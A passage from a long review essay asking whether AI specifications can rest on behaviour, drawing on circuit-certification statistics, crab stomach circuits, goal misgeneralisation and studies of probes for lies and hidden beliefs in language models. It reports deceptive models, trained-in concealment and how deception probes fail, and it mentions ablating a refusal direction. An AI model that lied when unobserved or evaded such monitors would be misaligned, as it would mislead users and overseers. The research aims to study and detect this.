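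He and colleagues' more general contribution is a theory of when experiments can establish a claim about mechanism at all. They consider all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and ask how easily the planned experiments could distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar of these. They call the answer an information distance, *D*. If *D* is zero, no number of experiments can certify the claim. If it is greater than zero, certification is possible, and needs on average at least

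log(1/*α*)/*D*

trials, where *α* is the acceptable risk of certifying a false claim.

Suppose the claim is that a particular set of heads passes on the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is *q*. The most similar mechanism that would make the claim false has a rate of exactly 0.9, so

*D* = *q* log(*q*/0.9) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/0.1).

If *q* is 0.95, *D* is about 0.017, and the experimenter needs at least about 180 trials to certify the claim with a 5% risk of error. If *q* is 0.91, the claim is only just true, *D* is about 0.0006, and the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials.

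The case where *D* = 0 matters most for anyone who hopes to learn about mechanisms from behaviour. He and colleagues built one network with feedback between its units and another that only passes signals along a chain. The two networks had the same response probabilities for every input at the moment the researchers read the output, so tests of inputs and outputs at that moment have *D* = 0 for telling them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 on which network it was after about 17 trials.

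They then audited seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. For each model and task, they searched for sets of heads that might be sufficient and ran a small pilot study to estimate how well those sets worked. They registered each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need, and tested it on new examples. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number needed fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. The usual practice of testing a circuit on a batch of examples and reading off the result is much less reliable. With 100 examples, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

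In one safety audit, the researchers used at most 200 interventions to certify that removing a single direction from the activations would stop more than 90% of refusals in the five models that usually refused harmful requests. These models refused 65–91% of harmful requests before the removal and no more than 1.4% afterwards.

Most of these certificates state that some small set of components is sufficient, which one good example can establish. Such a claim is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that other sets may be sufficient too. It is harder to establish that no other set is sufficient, because the experimenter has to rule out every alternative. He and colleagues needed about a thousand interventions to show that no single head in a model was enough, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair. One model had 165,600 pairs of heads and nearly 32 million sets of three.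 A guarantee that no part of a model plans deceptions looks more like this harder kind of claim.

### Agreement about what is near what

Despite this variety, some evidence suggests that models grow more alike as they improve. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that larger networks converge on a shared model of the world, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. To test such claims, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and measure whether both models represent the same items as similar to each other.

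*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that bigger models can look more alike by chance. Many similarity measures score wider layers higher even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

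Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counting only similarity above the level in the shuffled data. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same items near each other. If one model represents a picture of a cat as closest to pictures of a kitten and a lynx, another is likely to place the captions of those pictures close together too, though the distances may differ.

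Newer work mostly refines this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) interprets it as convergence in the relations between items rather than in their geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflicting verdicts to differences in how strict the criteria are, and find that two models' training determines which criteria they reliably meet. As with Clock and Pizza, much of the disagreement is about how fine-grained the comparison should be.

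Some of the similarity may come from the models' design rather than from what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. On a common measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found this measure, among others, to be inflated, so the exact figures may be too high. The trained models represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned about them differently. The paper compares them to mammals, which process the early stages of vision in much the same way but plan and act very differently.

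If models represent their inputs in similar ways, a method for reading facts from one model would be more likely to work on another, which would help a safety team find what a model knows. The similarity would help less with honesty or deception, which depend on what the model does with those facts. Two delivery programs could keep identical records of a bridge's condition, and one could still lie to customers about it.

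### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins give a more theoretical reason to expect convergence, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, they argue, the fewer ways there are to do it. Almost any network can learn to tell a square from a circle on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object, and those that can are more likely to resemble one another. Cao and Yamins use the principle to explain why networks trained on photographs come to resemble the visual areas of the brain, although nobody designed them to.

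On this argument, modular addition exaggerates how much networks vary because it is so easy. Two findings fit this argument. Méloux and colleagues found that small networks had fewer rival explanations when they had to learn more logic gates. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's full range of predictions.

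Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of the argument into theorems about networks with similar layers. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, and strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from their order and scale. They proved that if two neighbouring layers in one network are weakly aligned with their counterparts in another, and the task uses every unit in the first layer, then the first layer is also strongly aligned. This is because a typical unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, which creates a kink in its response. A linear map can stretch or mix activations but cannot remove a kink, so if one map works before the units respond and another works afterwards, the kinks in the two networks must coincide.

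Another theorem is that if two such networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and are about as small as the task allows, they are also weakly aligned at every earlier layer. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar solutions are probably inevitable for hard tasks.

The condition about size is demanding. Their theorem guarantees that the share of matching units is at least the number of units the task requires divided by the number in the layer. If a task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% must match. If the layer has 1,000, the guarantee falls to 8%. The number of circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 suggests that language models have many more units than a task requires.

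The theorems also cover only units that the task uses, which excludes any unit that never passes its threshold. The delivery program that calculates whether lying would be worthwhile, and always gets the answer no, might contain a unit for "lying would be worthwhile" that never switches on. A network with no spare capacity would not have this unit. In a larger network, the task could determine every unit that it uses without determining whether this one is present.

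## Do hidden differences show up in new conditions?

If two systems that behave alike now would also behave alike in all other conditions, a specification could safely ignore what happens inside them. Biologists have tested this on the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that moves the stomach in crabs and lobsters. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in turn. A pacemaker group fires first and briefly silences the other two, LP and PY, which then fire one after the other as they recover. The rhythm continues when researchers remove the ganglion and keep it in a dish, where they can test it under different conditions.

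### Twenty million stomach circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely such a circuit has to be tuned. They simulated it with three cells, one for each group, using five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Seven synapses, the junctions through which one cell affects another, connected the cells. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, which gave

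5 × 5 × 6 × 5<sup>4</sup> × 6<sup>3</sup> = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of them, or 20%, fired in the right order. The researchers then measured 15 features of the rhythms recorded from 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst, and kept only the simulated circuits that fell within the lobsters' normal range on every feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses still varied over the whole range tested, from no connection to one that almost completely controlled the receiving cell. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals. So many different circuits can produce the normal rhythm, but not every detail can vary freely.

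Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits vary. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, reports that the properties her group later measured in real cells varied two- to sixfold from animal to animal. That is far less than the range in the simulations, but still a lot for circuits that produce the same rhythm.

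She also explains why we can't define a normal cell by averaging normal ones. Researchers averaged the settings of 164 simulated cells that each fired one spike per burst, but a new cell built with those averages fired three. Averaging makes sense when measurements vary because the recording is imperfect, as Bernard (2023) points out in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, but here the cells themselves differ.

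This is another case of degeneracy. *Degeneracy in epilepsy*, a review, distinguishes degeneracy, in which different parts do the same job, from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. An umbrella and a raincoat, for example, are degenerate. Both keep off the rain, but they perform differently in a gale, whereas two identical umbrellas would perform the same.

### Heat and acid

Heat is a good test of whether differences inside the circuit matter, because it speeds up every process in a nerve cell, but by different factors. Suppose a cell needs 10 units of current, which flow through two kinds of channel in its membrane. Each 10°C of warming doubles the current through the first kind and triples the current through the second. At 11°C, one crab's cell gets 8 units through the first kind and 2 through the second, and another crab's cell gets 2 and 8, so both have 10 units. At 31°C, the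 first cell has 8 × 4 + 2 × 9 = 50 units and the second has 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80.

In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks, then removed their ganglia and warmed the ganglia in steps. Between 7 and 23°C, the circuits all responded in much the same way. The rhythm became about four times as fast, but each group of cells fired at almost the same point in the cycle. Above 23°C, the circuits diverged. Some kept a steady rhythm up to 31°C. In others, the LP neuron fell silent while the rest kept firing, or the PY neurons fired continuously while the rest fell silent, or the rhythm alternated between normal stretches and breakdowns.

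Heat damage does not explain this, because the study included only circuits that recovered on cooling. When the researchers heated one circuit to 31°C a second time, it broke down in much the same way as before. Tang and colleagues reasoned that circuits with similar settings would have failed in similar ways, so the settings must have differed between animals. The argument is indirect, but it agrees with the measurements from other animals.

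Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the pacemaker from the other cells. Of 14 pacemakers heated to as much as 31°C, three kept speeding up, seven stopped, and four levelled off or slowed down. In their mathematical model, a pacemaker whose processes all sped up by the same factor would run faster but never stop. When the factors differed, models that had behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly at high temperatures.

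Changing the acidity gave similar results. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, tested 15 stomach circuits and 15 heart circuits from crabs. All had a normal rhythm at pH 7.8, and the rhythms generally held up between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At pH 5.5, 14 of the stomach circuits stopped firing, but only 6 of the heart circuits became less regular. In strongly alkaline solutions the heart circuits did worse than the stomach circuits, even though the two kinds use almost the same set of channel genes. Stomach circuits that were slow at normal acidity tended to stay slow at the extremes, so ordinary behaviour did give one clue to behaviour in the new conditions.

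Testing one stress at a time can miss failures that occur only when two are combined. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) found in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations* that below 25°C, none of 15 circuits in an ordinary solution lost its normal rhythm for more than 5% of the time. At 23°C, 2 of 8 circuits in an acidic solution and 2 of 6 in an alkaline one lost it for longer than that. A tester with ten stresses would have 45 pairs and 120 sets of three to try.

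An animal's history can also leave hidden differences. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes crabs caught after an unusually warm winter. The crabs' rhythms looked normal at low temperatures but did not fail until 36 or 37°C, higher than the researchers had ever seen. Marder later called such differences "cryptic changes" because only an extreme condition reveals them.

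Recent modelling suggests that hidden differences commonly show up in new conditions in degenerate systems. In *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes*, Cafaro, Bernard and colleagues (2026) simulated a nerve cell with 500 combinations of channel settings, each at 20 levels of potassium in the surrounding fluid. Simulated cells that fired in the same pattern at one level could fire in different patterns at another. As potassium rose, some went through the same sequence of patterns but switched between them at different levels.

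These experiments are good evidence for the implementation view. "Pacemaker, then LP, then PY" describes every healthy circuit but doesn't predict which circuits will fail at 27°C. Cao would say that a full account of a neuron's causal role should include its response to heat. Even without that detail, though, the simple description held for all the animals over most of the temperatures that crabs normally encounter.

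The crab is also an imperfect model for alignment because its circuits broke down in the heat, whereas the systems that most worry safety researchers would remain competent in new conditions but use that competence for a different goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation.

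During training, the goals "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same moves, so the reward could not favour one over the other. Agents with these goals would still run different algorithms in the coarse sense that matters for a specification, because one would aim for the coin and the other for the end of the level. The crab circuits, by contrast, seemed to carry out the same steps with different settings.

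More varied training helps. The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ignored it in tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the experiment was repeated with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent could find coins anywhere in new levels. This remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to think of moving the coin. Game designers can easily list the things that always occur together in their game. The developers of a language model would have to do the same for its training text, where truth may nearly always occur together with what a rater finds convincing.

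*CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy. Its agent also trained on levels with the coin at the end, but it kept learning in the new levels without reward information. According to the paper, it learned the correct goal. This could be useful when a system can safely explore new conditions before it has to act in them, but a developer could not use it to find out beforehand which goal an ordinary agent had learned.

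Two agents can also come to differ when their training differs only in ways that seem irrelevant. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training, for instance to set the starting weights. The models in each set did about equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, such as medical images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Developers usually choose the model with the best score on ordinary test data, but these scores are too close to show which model will do well on the stress tests.

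Both studies are several years old and used much simpler systems than today's language models, but they show that systems that perform equally well in training conditions can behave differently when given a new kind of input. Later work has examined networks that give the same outputs for every input.

### Two identical skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input, and no further test input could distinguish the two.

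The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site then made a new generation through small random changes to the networks that generated the parents. The first network's picture was a skull, which nobody was aiming for at the start. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues used the same arrangement of layers with random starting weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. The copy was effectively perfect.

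The researchers could also display each internal unit's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units handled the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the units showed a patchwork of irregular patterns, with no symmetry until the final layer. Gradually changing single weights in the bred network made the mouth open and close or one eye wink, while changing single weights in the copy smeared the skull and destroyed its symmetry.

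Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others. A variable can be spread across several units, so they checked whether the organisation looked tidier when they combined the units differently. It did not, and changing many weights together gave the same contrast.

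This is a position paper about a toy problem, and its examples are a few pictures that people had already chosen as interesting. The two networks were also produced in very different ways. Picbreeder changed the weights at random in each generation and people kept the results they liked, which probably favoured networks that still drew something recognisable after a change. Nothing in the copy's training rewarded this. The comparison shows that networks with identical outputs can be organised differently inside, but it does not establish that large language models are organised like the copy.

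For evidence about language models, Kumar and colleagues use GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 in all three trials with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign that it used different procedures for different objects. Six trials are few, though, and the model could also have used the same procedure after getting one of the counts wrong. Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs fade as models get larger, but argue that the internal disorder may remain, as it does in the network that produces the perfect skull.

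*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when a network's outputs determine its internal organisation. It covers networks that have two layers of weights and only multiply and add. The simplest case has one weight in each layer, like the two small networks whose weights were 1 and 1, and 10 and 0.1. The output is *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*, which is the same for both pairs of weights.

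Noise in the input cannot distinguish these pairs. If the input is off by *e*, the output is off by *w*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub>*e*, which is just *e* in both cases. Noise in the weights can. If each weight is off by a small random amount with variance *s*<sup>2</sup>, the average squared error in the output is approximately

*s*<sup>2</sup>(*w*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *w*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)*x*<sup>2</sup>.

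The bracket equals 2 for weights of 1 and 1, and 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1. So a network that has to tolerate faulty weights must keep the two weights equal in size.

Braun and colleagues proved results of this kind for larger networks. In one of their examples, a network learns where various items belong in a hierarchy. They could choose weights so that the network's internal representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant when plotted, while the network still gave all the right answers. Such arrangements were still possible when the network was robust to noisy inputs or performed well on new data, but not when it was robust to noise in its weights. That kind of robustness required items close in the hierarchy to have similar representations, so the whole arrangement could only be rotated or reflected. They found the same pattern in simulations of more realistic networks.

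Conversely, two networks can have identical representations but use them to compute different functions, like the delivery programs with identical records of a bridge.

Braun and colleagues' result may help to explain the skulls, since Picbreeder's random changes are a kind of noise in the weights. It also connects the skulls to the crabs, because heat changes the settings of a crab's circuit rather than its input. Circuits that had seemed the same behaved differently when heated.

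### If a difference shows, is it behaviour?

A behaviourist can give the same answer to all these cases. If a difference between two systems would show in their behaviour in some condition, a complete behavioural specification already includes it. The game agent was always disposed to run past a coin in the middle of a level, even while every coin was at the end. The crab's LP cell was disposed to fall silent at 31°C while the crab was still in cold water. If a difference would never show in any condition, a safety team has no reason to care about it.

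This works well for the coin, because a level with the coin in the middle is just another input. The skulls are harder, because the two networks agree on every input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), commenting on Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis, describes such representations as observationally equivalent but not equivalent under intervention. A behaviourist who wants to include the difference would have to write a condition such as "if the third weight in the fifth layer doubled", which refers to the network's parts.

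The behaviourist can account for some of these differences by describing changes from outside. Anyone can ask what a circuit would do at 31°C without knowing what is in it. Likewise, a trainer can supply examples and scores without knowing what any weight does. A broader behaviourism could therefore treat everything that might happen to a system, including further training, as one long input.

This broader version is stronger than the one Block attacked because it distinguishes his lookup table from a program that computes its answers, without examining the inside of either. Correcting one answer has wider effects in the program than in the table.

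Someone could train almost any model to lie, so if honesty depended on what a model would say after any possible training, almost no model would be honest. The behaviourist therefore has to separate conditions that reveal a disposition from conditions that create one. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem, and checked that the circuits recovered on cooling. By that standard, a model already has the disposition to lie if it lies when it sees signs that nobody is checking and tells the truth when the signs disappear, whereas a model that lies after a month of training on lies has acquired the disposition through that training.

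Other cases are less clear. Suppose a model starts lying after a few steps of training on something unrelated and keeps lying. The training might have released a tendency that was already there, or it might have produced a new one. The natural way to decide is to check whether the mechanism that produces the lies existed before the training, but that is not a purely behavioural question. The behaviourist could instead set a limit, such as a hundred steps of training, and count any tendency that appears within it as already there. The limit would need a justification, and the most obvious one is that so little training could not have built the mechanism from nothing.

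Even if the behaviourist can draw this line, the reply changes the dispute, because the definition now depends on conditions that nobody has tried, including some that nobody can try safely. The behavioural and algorithmic views might then agree about nearly every system anyone could build, though they would still disagree about why a system counts as honest. The urgent question for a developer would be how to predict what a system will do in new conditions before they arise.

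Behaviour can provide part of the answer. The behaviour of the slow stomach circuits partly predicted their response to acid, and varied training made an agent more likely to learn to pursue the coin. But heat and acid also have combined effects, so conditions have to be tested together as well as separately, and the number of tests grows quickly.

Knowing a circuit's internal settings does not guarantee that researchers can predict its behavior either. Prinz and colleagues knew every setting of their simulated circuits, but for many of them the settings did not obviously explain the output. Hampton and colleagues found it hard to tell from how a rhythm failed which property was responsible. Researchers generally had to run a simulated circuit at a higher temperature to find out how it would behave there.

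Developers can do the same with a network, and more easily than biologists can with a crab, because they know every weight exactly and can run as many copies as they like. The hard part is choosing which conditions to try, and even a rough understanding of the mechanism could help with that. If researchers had found that the game agent's moves depended on an internal signal for the wall and hardly at all on one for the coin, they would have had a reason to test the agent with the coin somewhere else.

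## Do deception, honesty and goals have findable inner states?

"The model is deceiving its user" describes a model by its beliefs and aims, while "these attention heads copy the recipient's name" describes the steps by which a network reaches its answer. Anyone who hopes to detect deception by looking inside a network needs to know how these two kinds of description are related. Researchers could learn a great deal about a network's steps without learning how they relate to its beliefs and aims.

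### One variable, several, or none

A safety team's job would be easiest if each state corresponded to one variable. Refusal seems to come close. In He and colleagues' audit, removing a single direction from the activations stopped nearly all of the models' refusals, so a monitor may be able to read "the model has decided to refuse" directly. If deception worked the same way, the monitor would only have to check one number.

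Deception might instead be made up of simpler states. A model that plans a deception has to represent the truth, predict what the listener will believe after each possible message, and choose a message based on those predictions. Each of these steps could have its own variable even if no variable represents deception itself. A detector would then have to check how the steps work together, because a model helping to write a detective story also represents who committed the crime and predicts what readers will think.

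The model might also store the same thing in several forms. Suppose it holds a fact in three slightly different forms and uses whichever suits the phrasing of the question. A probe trained on one form would miss the other two.

The hardest case is a state that no part of the system represents. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece lets the piece behind it threaten something, and an opponent can count on this. But the program only generates and scores positions, so each discovered attack emerges separately from the search, and no variable stands for "discovered attack". Dennett's chess program had a similar tendency to bring its queen out early. Smith and colleagues call such states tacit. They doubt that language models work in exactly this way, but use the example to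 show that a reliable pattern of behaviour need not have a common inner cause.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way the buildings and people he has already seen are organised, not another building. Someone who searches a network for its deception variable may be making the same mistake.

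A visitor to Oxford could find out whether it has a university by learning how its colleges and offices work together. Similarly, a model might simulate a listener's reaction to many possible replies and send the one the simulated listener approves of most. The model may have no internal state that represents "deceiving", but an engineer could still find the simulated listener and see that its simulated beliefs determine which reply the model sends. If deception is tacit in this way, a detector that reads one variable would miss it, but an algorithmic definition might still work because it describes how a system's states are connected.

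A detector that works may have found a correlate of lying or a state that realises it. Suppose an engineer finds a digit in a delivery program's memory that is 1 whenever the program lies about a bridge. If the program lies only to customers, the digit may record that the person asking is a customer. It would then be a correlate of lying, and would still be 1 if someone repaired the program to tell customers the truth. If switching the digit to 0 makes the program tell the truth, the digit is a realiser, but only in this program. Another program might do the same job with a different part of its memory. The two programs would share a causal role, which the engineer can describe by saying what sets the digit and what the digit changes.

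### When is an inner state a belief?

Lying depends on what the speaker believes, so several researchers began by looking for beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers decode from the state is mostly true;
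2. coherence: the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another and do not change when someone rephrases a sentence;
3. uniformity: the same method of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers;
4. use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A probe's accuracy does not by itself show that it detects truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had found a correlate of truth. Negation is easy to test for, but other correlates are harder to separate from truth, because any usable test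 set consists of settled facts, and nearly all settled facts are also widely believed and easy to check online.

Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not give high probability to both "even" and "odd". But an inner state that tracks what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that an earlier method based on coherence was also fragile.

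The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction separating true from false sentences about cities seemed to differ between positive and negative sentences. This is roughly what one would expect if a model stored truth in more than one form. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better decoding methods might make easier to meet.

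A realiser differs from a mere correlate in that the model uses it, which is close to what the definition of honesty as a causal role required of a belief. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using that state. A general test is harder to design, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would say different things. Researchers therefore need to know something about what a model is trying to do before they can tell what a belief should lead it to say.

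Many philosophers think a system can have beliefs without having any particular inner representation of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) base a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions called for a probability and others for a decision. They tried to predict some of a model's answers from the others, using a single number *z* for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

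When a question tells the model to act if the probability exceeds a threshold *τ*, one version of their formula is

log-odds of acting = *α* + *β*[log-odds(*z*) − log-odds(*τ*)],

where *β* measures how consistently the model acts on its belief and *α* allows for a general bias towards acting. Suppose *α* is 0, *β* is 3, and the model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.6, or odds of 1.5. A threshold of one third has odds of 0.5. The belief's odds are 3 times as large, so the odds of recommending a test are 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 to 1, or 96%. With a threshold of three quarters, the ratio is one half and the probability is 11%.

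For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the method also worked on kinds of decisions and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it.

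This is good evidence that capable models' answers are consistent, as if they came from one belief. It does not show where in the model that belief is, and the belief could be tacit. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully while they reasoned, so anyone comparing a probe's reading with what a model "believes" has to specify the point in the reasoning at which they are comparing them.

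### Probes for deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect an intention to deceive. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), each training example pairs an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive with the beginning of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". The text stops before it becomes true or false, so the probe has to use the activations to distinguish which instruction the model received.

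On some tests, including one where a model conceals insider trading, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of innocent ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual words or parts of words instead of the average for each reply. After they corrected this, the detection rate on a set of role-play examples fell from 96% to 73.2%.

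A very high score can also be a warning sign. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that learned to separate lies from honest answers about geography, then separated them perfectly in science and history. But every lie followed a prompt that opened with an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

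Natarajan and colleagues tested how well one probe detects different kinds of deception, using ten datasets and Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. A probe trained with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. When they chose the best probe for each dataset from a set trained on instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the average rose to 0.797. They made that choice after seeing the results, so 0.797 is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of performance on new data. On one set of questions from the MASK benchmark, the original probe scored 0.374, meaning it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions.

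Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations differ between honest and deceptive replies within each setting, but not in the same way from one setting to the next. This counts against the simplest hope, that a single direction represents all deception. Deception may have several realisers, or each probe may have learned something peculiar to its dataset, such as a topic or a style. Deciding between these explanations would take interventions as well as scores.

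### Who is really lying?

Researchers can learn from a deception detector's mistakes only if they know which replies were deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention, described its own calm expression, and assured the president that everything was secure. It seems to have been writing fiction, so a detector that did not flag this reply might be correct.

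Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to talk the model out of this by ordinary questioning. They think it had actually come to believe it was Qwen. If so, it was being honest when it denied being Gemini, but a tester who had established its "real" belief in another conversation would have counted the denials as lies.

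Labels can also be wrong because of errors in the recorded answers. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check a widely used dataset in which models supposedly give false answers to avoid helping with something dangerous. The checker's assessment conflicted with the recorded correct answer in 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained models whose beliefs they could check. They used two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, and produced 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One version's reasoning states that the user is a woman, but when the user asks, it answers that it has no information about her gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised response, they asked for things such as a French translation, where the speaker's gender changes some word endings. Versions based on the older model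 used the hidden belief in 60% of such cases, and versions based on the newer one in 78%. A model could often answer well without using the belief, so the belief was not necessarily missing in the other cases.

They then tested several detectors, training each one separately for every model. One followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. Another used the model's activations as it answered yes or no to "did you lie?" after a reply. On models that had only been instructed to lie, these two detectors had median balanced accuracies (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) of 0.85 and 0.81. On models trained to lie, the figures fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

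The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. The first did no better than chance even when the researchers instructed a model, rather than trained it, to hide what it knew about a user's gender, so it probably never covered that kind of lie. The second worked well in that condition, scoring 0.85, and did worse only when training had produced the lie. Part of the drop may also come from the researchers' choice of thresholds, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the models trained to lie. The activations still correlated with lying, but too weakly to support a confident claim about any single reply.

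A third method, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answers, did better, reaching 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair, because they had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. But Smith and colleagues think that current models mostly need written reasoning to carry out complicated deception. For now, many strategic lies may share an inner step that anyone can read. If later models can plan without writing anything down, that step will no longer be a necessary part of the causal role.

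Choosing examples this way is also circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first detect the belief it is hiding, so their examples include only lies that some method can already detect.

### The same denial, true and false

The sentence "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the speaker knows the answer and honest otherwise. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used this to separate lying from the wording of the lie. Their examples came from a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. One model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, gave exactly that sentence 78 times as a lie and 112 times as an honest denial.

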